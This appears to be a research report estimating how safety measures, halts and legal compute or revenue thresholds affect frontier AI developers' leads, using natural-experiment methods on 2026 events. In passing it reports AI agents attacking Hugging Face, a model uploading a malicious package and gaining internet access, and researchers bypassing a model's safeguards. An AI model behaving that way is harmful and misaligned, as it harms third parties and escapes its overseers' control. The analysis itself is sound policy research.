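A rough calculation shows how much the compute used by a safeguard could slow research. Suppose a developer splits a fixed amount of compute evenly between research and serving customers, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025. If a safeguard raises the compute needed for all customer traffic by 23.7%, and the developer takes the extra from research, research compute falls by 23.7%. At OpenAI's recent rate of growth, that is a setback of a little over two months. If the 2026 system adds 3.5% as much, or about 0.8%, the setback is about two days. Only the two-month setback could matter in a race where the leaders are one point apart.

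The comparison also shows how selection can bias this evidence. Cunningham and colleagues write that the 2025 system's cost and refusals limited its use in practice. If companies mostly wait to deploy safeguards until they are cheap, the cost of deployed safeguards will understate what a more cautious company would pay.

### What Moonshot's filter removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried a similar comparison on a model with about 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. While extending Kimi K3's training to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, attributes this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in later reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the general coding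 tasks.

It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each had three attempts to turn recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel into working attacks. The version without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of tasks and the released model on 81.0%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%.

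Moonshot intended this loss, so it isn't part of the alignment tax, but it could still look like part of it in a capability index that included this test, because it would lower Moonshot's score. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot measured DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash at 85.7% on the same test. Kimi trailed DeepSeek by 4.7 points with the filter and would have led by 4.8 without it.

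Some of the intended loss may also affect legitimate users. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code for flaws, and defenders often need to know whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. The 9.5 points may therefore reflect both a reduction in danger and less help for people who protect software.

The filter's effect on general skill is harder to determine, because neither Maier nor Constantin reports a general score for the unfiltered version. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* claims that the released model improved on Kimi K3 in every domain, and reports a rise from 55.95% to 61.2% on the company's own test of long coding projects. But Kimi K3 is a poor control, because Kimi K3.1 Pro also had much more training after the initial stage. The 5.25-point rise could come entirely from the extra training, with no loss from the filter, or it could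 combine, for example, an 8-point gain from training with a 2.75-point loss from the filter.

Comparisons with rivals rule out only a very large loss. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it also passed GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. These results would be hard to explain if the filter had badly damaged the model's coding, but they are consistent with a loss of two or three points. Moonshot could measure any loss by running its general tests on the version it already has without the cuts.

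### How often Claude Fable 5 hands over to a weaker model

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, with added guardrails for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation attempts. When a guardrail flags a message, the system can pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so the user gets a poorer answer instead of a refusal.

Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis tested the model before its release and recorded it in about 8% of tasks on its Intelligence Index, mostly in science questions, but at a rate of only 2% on its test of office work (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). These figures are compatible, because a session can contain many messages and exams have far more hard chemistry than most people's work does. An average also hides differences between users. A biologist could lose access to the better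 model in most sessions while an accountant never notices the guardrail.

In one respect, the test tasks measure the tax better than real traffic does. Artificial Analysis was running a test, so every flagged task was a legitimate request, while Anthropic's figure includes requests from people who were trying to do harm.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the effect on scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53% and handed over 9% of the questions. Opus 4.8 was more than 7 points behind, so assume that it scores 46%, and that the flagged questions are about as hard as the rest. If x is Fable 5's score on the questions it answered itself, then:

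(0.91 × x) + (0.09 × 46) = 53

This gives x ≈ 53.7, so the guardrails lowered the score by about 0.7 points. The loss would be larger if Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 is greatest in the sciences that trigger the guardrails. It could not exceed 9 points, which would require Fable 5 to get every flagged question right and Opus 4.8 to get them all wrong. Anyone with access to Mythos 5 could measure the loss directly by giving it and Fable 5 the same exam.

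The guardrails somewhat lowered Fable 5's performance in public tests, but Anthropic kept its lead in them. Even with the handovers, Fable 5 ranked first on the index, nearly 5 points ahead of the best model from any other company.

### Costs and benefits outside the comparison

These experiments measure how much a finished safeguard weakens a model or raises its running costs, but not how much work went into building the safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, including co-founder Jared Kaplan. The 3.5% in the paper's table doesn't include their time, and the comparison can't show what they would otherwise have built.

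These comparisons also leave out delays. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would slow work on its Astra model until it had the right safeguards against cyberattacks, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Testing the finished model with and without those safeguards would show none of the effect of that delay.

The comparison also excludes any customers or recruits that a safeguard attracts, and a rival's decision to copy it. Suppose a safeguard lowers a model's score by 1 point and diverts staff who would have added another 2 points. If it also attracts researchers who add 2 points, and a rival adopts the same safeguard and loses 1 point, the developer's lead doesn't change. If it attracts nobody and the rival doesn't adopt it, the lead shrinks by 3 points. A perfect experiment on the model would measure a 1-point drop in both cases.

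## Halts, delays and withheld releases as natural experiments

Real halts and late releases could show how much a delay affects a developer's lead, an effect that tests on a finished model don't measure. In 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models for 18 days, and Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed themselves down more than once. A halt is a good natural experiment only if its cause had nothing to do with the developer's prospects. Judging a halt requires knowing who decided on it and why, what actually stopped, which company could serve as a comparison, and what else changed at the time.

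### Estimating what would have happened

A difference-in-differences study subtracts the change in unaffected companies from the change in the affected one:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

If a company that halts training gains 3 points in six months while its rivals gain 5, the estimated effect of the halt is −2 points. The subtraction removes lasting differences between the companies, such as better researchers, and anything that helps them all equally, such as cheaper chips. The estimate is right only if the company would have improved as fast as its rivals without the halt, which statisticians call the parallel-trends assumption.

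A lead is a difference between two companies, so a change in the lead is a difference-in-differences estimate with the rival as the comparison. Anyone who attributes a shrinking lead to a halt therefore assumes that the lead would otherwise have stayed the same.

The synthetic control method compares the affected company with a weighted mix of other companies instead of a single rival. The analyst picks weights that make the mix follow the affected company's record before the event, then uses the mix's later progress to estimate how that company would have progressed without the event. In this invented example, three companies have equal scores when one of them halts.

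| Company | 6 months before | 3 months before | At the halt | 3 months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halted company | 42 | 49 | 56 | 61 |
| Rival P | 40 | 48 | 56 | 64 |
| Rival Q | 48 | 52 | 56 | 60 |
| 75% P and 25% Q | 42 | 49 | 56 | 63 |

The halt seems to lower the company's score by 3 points compared with P alone, and to raise it by 1 compared with Q alone. The mix of P and Q exactly matches the company's scores from before the halt, so its estimate of a 2-point loss is more believable than either of the others.

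GitHub (2024) interviewed a researcher who used the two methods together to estimate how access to ChatGPT affected the average country. There are enough countries for this, but too few frontier developers. Researchers often check such results by pretending that each unaffected company had the halt and seeing whether equally large gaps appear. With six companies, the halted one would show the biggest gap by chance one time in six. Developers' scores also stay flat for months and then jump when a new model comes out, so a result can depend on which developer launched a model just before the measurement.

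### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and let it return in late April. The regulator acted over privacy, which was unrelated to how well Italian programmers were working, and the ban reached the whole country at once. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) argues that a sudden loss of access like this is better evidence of a tool's effects than people's own decisions to adopt it, because early adopters may differ in skill, motivation or the work they have to do.

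*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to study more than 36,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the first four after it began, excluding Good Friday.

Several of their checks would also suit a study of AI developers. They tested whether less experienced users in Italy and elsewhere were already following different trends before the ban. They repeated the analysis for an imaginary ban a week earlier, and for the working week before Easter in 2022. They also dropped each comparison country in turn, in case one of them was producing the result.

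Three versions of this research have very different results. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the earliest, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), with a 2024 paper.

| Study | Comparison countries | Time studied after the ban began | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | 2 working days | About 50% fewer software releases |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days | No significant overall change in output |
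| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | France, Portugal | 8 weeks, including 4 after access returned | 6.4% lower productivity without ChatGPT |

The 50% figure measures a rare event, publishing a release, over two days, and covers only users who listed an employer or other organization. On an average day about 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. The three other measures of activity showed no significant change.

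The later studies also disagree about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced users became more active without ChatGPT and that project owners accepted more of their code, perhaps because they no longer lost time to ChatGPT's mistakes. Bonabi and colleagues found that novices had gained the most productivity from ChatGPT. They object that four days is too short to study, since software work runs in cycles of design, coding and testing. Their longer period is better for measuring lasting effects, but it also leaves more time for unrelated events to affect the results.

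Many Italians found ways around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared Google searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, in Italy and in a synthetic Italy built from other European Union countries. On the first working day, Italy's search index was 52 percentage points higher. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, also kept working. The studies therefore estimate the effect of making one tool harder to reach, which is probably smaller than the effect of losing AI help altogether.

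None of these studies measured OpenAI's lead. OpenAI kept its researchers, its chips and nearly all its customers, so a change in Italian programmers' output is almost no evidence of how fast its next model improved. The design is still the best model for studying a halt. But even with tens of thousands of people, a clear date and an outside cause, the results changed with the length of the period studied, and results from a single halted developer would be less robust.

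### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department told the company it needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for all customers. Its other models stayed online, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

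The department withdrew the order on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* gives both dates). Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

On June 16, with the order in force, Artificial Analysis (2026) still listed Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index with 60 points, five ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By July 17 Anthropic's lead had shrunk to one point. Counting only models that the public could use at the time gives a different result, so the four-point drop is not a reliable measure of the withdrawal's effect.

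| Period in 2026 | Anthropic's best available model | OpenAI's best available model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before June 9 | Opus 4.8: 56 | GPT-5.5: 55 | 1 |
| June 9 to 12 | Fable 5: 60 | GPT-5.5: 55 | 5 |
| During the order | Opus 4.8: 56 | GPT-5.5: 55 | 1 |
| July 1 until GPT-5.6 launched | Fable 5: 60 | GPT-5.5: 55 | 5 |
| July 17 | Fable 5: 60 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 | 1 |

The order immediately cut Anthropic's lead among available models from five points to one, and the lead fully recovered when Fable 5 returned. OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6, and by mid-July the lead was back to one point, where it had been before Fable 5 came out. The five-point figure was measured in the days just after Anthropic's launch, when a company's lead is usually near its peak.

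The order could have caused the July drop only by speeding up OpenAI or by stopping Anthropic from releasing something better. OpenAI's model was almost certainly well advanced before the order. Mayer Brown reports that on June 26 another developer announced it had shown its next models to the government and would release them first to a small group of trusted partners. The law firm doesn't name the developer, but the description fits OpenAI, which launched GPT-5.6 publicly by July 10. Two weeks is far too short to build a frontier model. The same reasoning applies to the new models from xAI, Meta and Moonshot, which all came out between July 8 and 16, according to Artificial Analysis.

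A slowdown inside Anthropic is harder to rule out. The order didn't require the company to stop training models, but it barred foreign employees from using its two best ones. The department exempted them from the ban on Mythos 5 on June 26, so researchers who relied on that model may have gone two weeks without it. Others spent part of the period investigating the government's complaint and building a new safeguard. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic's next major release, Fable 5.1, came on September 1. Outsiders don't know whether it would have come sooner without the order.

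### Why the order was not a random shock

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. The government was worried about the model's unusually strong hacking skills, so the choice of target depended on capability.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputes that the model posed a special danger. It says that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code in the report. If so, the order was closer to random, which would make it a better natural experiment. But even if the fear of Fable 5 was mistaken, it could have depended on the model's reputation as the strongest public model.

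Anthropic also changed Fable 5 before restoring access, adding a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. A company that used the model less in July than in early June might have been reacting to the new classifier rather than to the 18 days without access.

Government action also affected OpenAI, the comparison case. OpenAI gave trusted partners GPT-5.6 about two weeks before everyone else because of a government request. Without that request, OpenAI might have closed the gap in June, so the request may have prolonged Anthropic's lead. The cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune that the order could have a "chilling effect" and make OpenAI think twice about its next release. Mayer Brown considered the use of export controls on access to an AI model unprecedented and warned that other companies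 could face the same treatment.

Using a Chinese developer, Moonshot, as the comparison avoids the American restrictions but creates a larger problem. Moonshot's best listed score rose from 43 to 57 between June 16 and July 17, while Anthropic's stayed at 60. The estimated effect is then 0 − 14 = −14 points, compared with −4 when OpenAI is the comparison. Neither estimate measures the order's effect, and they differ because the rivals' latest launches improved their scores by different amounts.

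### Usage and revenue during the order

The order is better suited to measuring how a withdrawal affects customers and sales. Its original terms would have allowed a natural comparison, because American customers could have kept Fable 5 while foreign customers lost it. Anthropic disconnected everyone, which removed that comparison.

A smaller natural experiment is still possible, because on June 26 the government let some American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again before other partners. Anthropic could compare their activity with that of the partners who had to wait. But the government chose these organizations because their work was important, so they may have resumed using the model faster than others would have.

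Anthropic hasn't published daily usage or sales for the period, and its quarterly revenue figures are too coarse to show the effect. Revenue was about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or roughly $127 million a day and $2.3 billion over 18 days. If Fable 5 would have added 10% to sales during that time, the loss would have been $230 million. That is 2% of the quarter's revenue, much smaller than the 45% rise in revenue between the second and third quarters. Some customers would also have switched to Opus 4.8 and kept paying Anthropic.

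Any of several other events that month could have changed customers' or investors' behaviour even without the order. Anthropic's new 30-day data retention rule began on the day Fable 5 launched. Fortune (2026) reported on June 11 that researchers were angry because the company had hidden when Fable 5's safeguards were changing its answers, and Anthropic apologized. Fortune (2026) also reported that the company had just filed confidentially to go public.

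Forecasts made before and after an event offer another kind of counterfactual. FutureSearch estimated when Anthropic would go public, first without the order and then with it. The middle of its range moved from December 20 to December 15, but its estimated chance of a listing before May 21, 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic went public on November 19. Comparing paired forecasts doesn't require an unaffected company for comparison, but it shows only the effect the forecaster expected the order to have.

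### How the choice of moment biases an estimate

When a company halts voluntarily, its reasons for the timing can distort the result. Suppose a developer's lead jumps to 5 points whenever it launches a model, then falls by 1 point a month as rivals catch up, and that a halt always reduces the lead by 1 point. The developer launches again when the lead reaches 1.

If the developer halts just after a launch, its lead falls from 5 to 2 over two months. It would have fallen to 3 anyway, so the true effect of the halt is −1, but a simple before-and-after comparison gives an effect of −3. If the developer halts just before a launch, its lead rises from 1 to 4 instead of 5. The true effect is again −1, but the same comparison gives +3.

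Companies may also stop when stopping would delay them little, for example while they wait for new chips. An analyst who measured the effect of such a halt correctly could still underestimate the effect of one that a regulator imposed at a busier time.

### Mythos from February to June

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make one generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners could use them, for cyber defence. In a post quoted in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

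The dates make this plausible. No rival had a public model within a point of Fable 5 until GPT-5.6 came out in July, about five months after February. If the February model was already as good as Fable 5, Anthropic gave up roughly four of those five months, and the government's order used up more than half of the rest. But if Anthropic spent those four months improving the model, an earlier release would have had a smaller lead.

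Epoch AI's separate capability index gives a rough upper limit on how much the delay reduced Anthropic's public lead. Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, 0.8 points above OpenAI's best model. In early March, OpenAI had a model that scored at least 157.3, so Anthropic would have led by at most 5.2 points if it had released a model as good as Fable 5 then. By this measure, the delay reduced the lead by at most 4.4 points, or a little under four months of progress at the frontier's pace of about 14 points a year.

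Amodei was answering a critic who doubted Anthropic's commitment to safety, so he had a reason to emphasize the sacrifice. He was also one of the few people who could see the private scores. His estimate is useful evidence about a public lead, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's technology fell behind, since the company could still use the models itself.

The timing of Anthropic's delay makes it a poor guide to other delays, because the model's hacking skill, which led the company to wait, probably also put it well ahead of its rivals. A trailing company that held back a model for four months would have no lead to lose. Rivals also tend to close a large gap whether or not the leader delays, so simply comparing Anthropic's lead in February and June would overstate the delay's effect.

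The length of the delay also depended on Anthropic's other safeguards. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of staff working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams. Anthropic later explained that it also chose a very broad biology filter because a more precise one would have delayed the release by further weeks or months. A study that counted only days of delay would miss the reassigned staff and customers' frustration with the filter.

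There is less evidence about an earlier delay. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the new technology was. So much else changed over the following years that analysts can't attribute the company's later position to that delay.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

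OpenAI stopped part of its training after its own AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its coming Astra model might have critical hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and kept many other research jobs offline until they met stricter security rules.

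Anthropic is the obvious comparison for OpenAI's pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. OpenAI trailed Anthropic by one point in July and drew level on September 9, after both had launched new models. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore +1 point, which, taken at face value, would mean that pausing helped OpenAI.

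More likely, OpenAI had done most of the work on its September model before the pause, and any damage to the paused run would appear in a later model. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to the public Python library. Responding to that may have slowed Anthropic too.

OpenAI chose to pause because of a security failure, so part of the lost time went to repairs it would have had to make anyway. Comparing OpenAI with a company that had no such failure would therefore exaggerate the effect of caution. OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it doesn't separate necessary repairs from extra care.

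The new monitoring system could slow OpenAI more than the two-week pause. OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it watches. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't bill customers for it. OpenAI hasn't published how much of its research compute goes to activity that needs monitoring. If the share were half, and total compute stayed fixed, the system would take the equivalent of about 10% of research compute. That would be a setback of nearly a month at OpenAI's recent rate of growth.

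OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes this pause. By October 27 OpenAI was a point behind Anthropic again. The two pauses were so close together that a model launched in the autumn could have been delayed by both, and a one-point change is too small to attribute to either.

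### Anthropic's delay of its next model

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. No incident prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That makes the delay easier to interpret than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic had no recent failure that would have slowed it anyway.

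The announcement combined several measures. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to safety work. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before researchers may use a new model to help improve future ones. A later fall in Anthropic's lead could be due to any of these measures.

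The six-week delay could push back the model's release by more or less than six weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay applies to pretraining and not to all research and development. Engineers can use the time to prepare a better run, which might then finish sooner or produce a stronger model. But losing 100 colleagues could slow the remaining staff for longer than six weeks, and Amodei says he will extend the delay if safety work hasn't progressed enough by January.

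If the full six weeks carried through to the release, Anthropic would lose about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index at the usual rate of progress. That is twice its lead over OpenAI in June, so the delay could easily put it in second place. But the error ranges of the two companies' June scores overlapped almost completely, so an analyst might not be able to detect even the full loss. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

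The 14-day wait is probably much less important. Suppose a new model arrives every three months and makes research 20% faster than the previous one did. Researchers still have the older model during the wait, so they lose only the improvement, which sets them back a little over two days every three months. The setback would be larger if new models sped up research more, which is the situation the rule is meant to prepare for. Amodei has proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, which would set researchers back 10 to 15 days on the same assumptions.

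Anthropic again chose the timing of its delay. It had gone public 11 days earlier and raised $81 billion, so it could afford a delay that might have ruined a poorer company. Its development was also about twice as fast as a year before, according to an outside review by the nonprofit METR, so each lost week could have mattered more. It is unknown how much the money or the faster pace changed the damage from the delay.

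Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this doesn't prove that investors reward caution. To estimate an event's effect from a sudden price change, financial researchers need to know how the share normally moves, and Anthropic's had traded for less than two weeks. According to Gangwar, the company's new research on breaking encryption was also in the news, and it could have affected the price. Besides, a share price reflects expected profit, which can rise even when a developer's technical lead shrinks.

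OpenAI would be a weak comparison for this delay because its own largest run was on hold in August, and because Amodei is urging rivals to slow down too. If they do, Anthropic's lead could stay the same even though its progress has slowed. An analyst would do better to forecast Anthropic's next release from its past progress, record the forecast before January, and later compare the actual release with both the forecast and rivals' releases. The forecast would have to account for the recent acceleration. Otherwise it would be too low and make the delay look harmless.

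### What each event could identify

This ranking reflects how credibly each event could isolate the effect named beside it if the companies shared the relevant internal records. The two events with an outside cause rank first, but neither isolates the effect of safety effort on a developer's lead.

| Rank | Event | Who chose the timing | What it could identify | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
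| 1 | Italy's ChatGPT ban, 2023 | Italian regulator | Effect of losing ChatGPT on programmers' output | No measure of the developer's lead |
| 2 | Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government | Effect of an 18-day withdrawal on usage and sales | Other changes the same month, and no unaffected group of Fable 5 customers |
| 3 | Withholding of Mythos-class models, February to June 2026 | Anthropic | Public lead given up by a late release | Unknown quality of the February model |
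| 4 | Delay of Anthropic's next model, from November 2026 | Anthropic | Combined effect of later training and staff transfers on the next model | Several measures at once, and no result until the model is ready |
| 5 | OpenAI's August pause, 2026 | OpenAI, after a security failure | Research time and compute used by new safeguards | Repairs mixed with extra caution |
| 6 | OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | OpenAI, after a model gained internet access | Research time lost in 11 days | Overlap with the August pause |
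| 7 | Six-month delay of the first Claude | Anthropic | Very little about its later lead | Years of other changes |

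## Legal thresholds, random assignment and the data still missing

Companies and governments decided on most of the halts and delays of 2026 because of what particular models could do. A legal cutoff or a lottery assigns safety duties by a rule instead, so it could give a fairer comparison.

### How a cutoff can serve as an experiment

Regression discontinuity compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. Suppose a law requires extra safety work on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer slightly above that line and one slightly below it have almost the same resources, but only the first has to do the extra work. If capability otherwise rises smoothly with training compute, a sudden drop in capability at the line measures the law's effect.

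| Training compute (10²⁶ operations) | Extra safety duties | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | No | 48 |
| 0.9 | No | 49 |
| 1.1 | Yes | 49 |
| 1.2 | Yes | 50 |

The models with extra duties average 49.5, one point more than the others. But on both sides of the cutoff, each additional 0.1 of compute adds a point. Extended to the cutoff, the lower pair's trend reaches 50 and the upper pair's reaches 48. The duties therefore lowered capability by 2 points. The averages don't show this because the models with duties also had more compute.

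The method works only if developers cannot choose precisely which side of the threshold they land on, and nothing else that affects capability changes there. Crossing the threshold must also change how much safety work developers do, and there must be enough cases close to it. The result applies only to developers similar to those near the threshold.

### The current cutoffs in California and the EU

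California's SB 53 has a compute cutoff and a revenue cutoff, and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and the revenue total includes the developer's affiliates.

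The EU's AI Act has a lower compute cutoff and no revenue cutoff. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the dates.

| Law | Cutoff | Main duties above it | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents | From January 1, 2026 |
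| SB 53 | The same, plus more than $500 million in revenue the previous year | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarize risk assessments | From January 1, 2026 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, protect against theft | From August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026; older models have until August 2, 2027 |

Crossing the EU cutoff makes a model more likely to have the extra duties but does not guarantee it, because the European Commission's *Article 52* lets a developer argue that a model above the cutoff poses no systemic risk. It also lets the Commission designate models below the cutoff. An analyst can account for this by dividing the change in capability at the cutoff by the change in the probability of having the duties. If capability falls by 1 point while the share of models with duties rises from 20% to 70%, the estimated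 effect of the duties is −1 / 0.5 = −2 points.

Both cutoffs may change. The Commission has to amend its cutoff when technology makes it out of date, and the California Department of Technology has to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the state's definitions. A change could be more useful to researchers than the original cutoff. If California raised its compute cutoff to 10²⁷, developers whose largest models fell between the old and new cutoffs would lose their duties even though they had done nothing differently. An analyst could then compare their later progress with that of developers above both cutoffs, who would keep the duties.

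### Few developers near the line

The leading developers are far above California's $500 million revenue cutoff. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns that much in less than three days. The law also counts affiliates' revenue, so the AI divisions of Google and Meta would be above the cutoff however little they earned themselves.

The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill shows that legislators raised the revenue cutoff from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. If they chose the new cutoff to exempt particular companies, developers just below it could differ from those just above it in ways unrelated to revenue, such as political influence.

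More models fall near compute cutoffs, but they don't come from the companies competing for first place. In a 2025 list, Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and 22 more that might have been. Six of the 33 had estimates within 20% of that cutoff. They came from Aramco, Z.ai, Inflection, Mistral and Huawei, none of which had the leading model in 2026. Researchers might learn little about OpenAI or Anthropic from an accurate estimate for these companies.

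Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10²⁶, and Epoch AI called the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast 103 to 306 models above the lower EU threshold by the end of 2028.

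Even if more models exceed a compute threshold, there may not be more models near it. In Epoch AI's main projection, the compute used for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. A developer that kept up with this trend would go from half the threshold to double it in about 11 months, enough time to release only a few models.

Outsiders also can't reliably tell which side of a threshold a model is on. When developers don't publish enough detail, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, and in its tests these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations when the true figure was 0.79 × 10²⁵, which would put the model on the wrong side of the EU threshold. The method is a particular problem here because capability is also the outcome being studied. A model weakened by safety work would appear to have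 used less compute than it did.

### Staying below the line

A developer can avoid the duties by planning a training run that stops at 0.95 × 10²⁶ operations. It could also use more compute when the model answers questions, because SB 53 counts only training compute. Developers who avoid the duties probably differ from those who accept them. They may have few lawyers, oppose regulation or be unusually good at getting results from little compute. That skill would make models below the threshold look better for reasons unrelated to safety work.

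EU rules create a similar opportunity for companies that build on other developers' models. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A company modifying a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train could therefore use almost 10²⁵ more without taking on the original developer's duties.

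Analysts usually look for this behaviour by counting cases on each side of a legal threshold. A cluster just below and a gap just above suggest that companies are avoiding the threshold. But with half a dozen models near it, a cluster could easily be due to chance.

Even if no developer avoided the cutoff, a jump there would reflect several duties together. A developer that crosses California's revenue cutoff has to publish a framework, follow it, assess catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries. A study could measure the combined effect of these duties but not the effect of any single one. New York and Illinois will add more duties at closely matching cutoffs when their laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

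The package may also have changed very little for the leading companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies that had published safety policies by December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If a law mostly requires what companies already do, their progress will barely change at the cutoff, even if safety effort slows developers a lot.

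California may eventually stop exempting developers below its legal threshold. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations the state published in November 2026, which include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment. If every company had the same duties, researchers would have no exempt developers to compare with regulated ones.

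### Different start dates and different markets

When a rule applies to some developers before others, an analyst can compare their progress during the gap. State laws look promising for this because they take effect on different dates. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law, signed on July 6, 2026, as the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits and large developers' duty to publish a safety framework begin a year later.

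But the dates differ by state, and the large developers sell in all of them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws together have in effect become a national standard. Comparing Illinois with Texas could show differences in how people use AI, but Anthropic doesn't build a separate frontier model for each state.

A better source of variation is a clause that delays a developer's first audit until 90 days after it qualifies as large. A company that first qualified on January 1, 2029 would begin audits on April 1, 15 months after the established companies. Its progress during those 15 months could be compared with theirs. But it would be a smaller company whose revenue had just grown quickly, so the analyst would have to show that newly qualifying and established companies had been improving at similar rates before any audits began.

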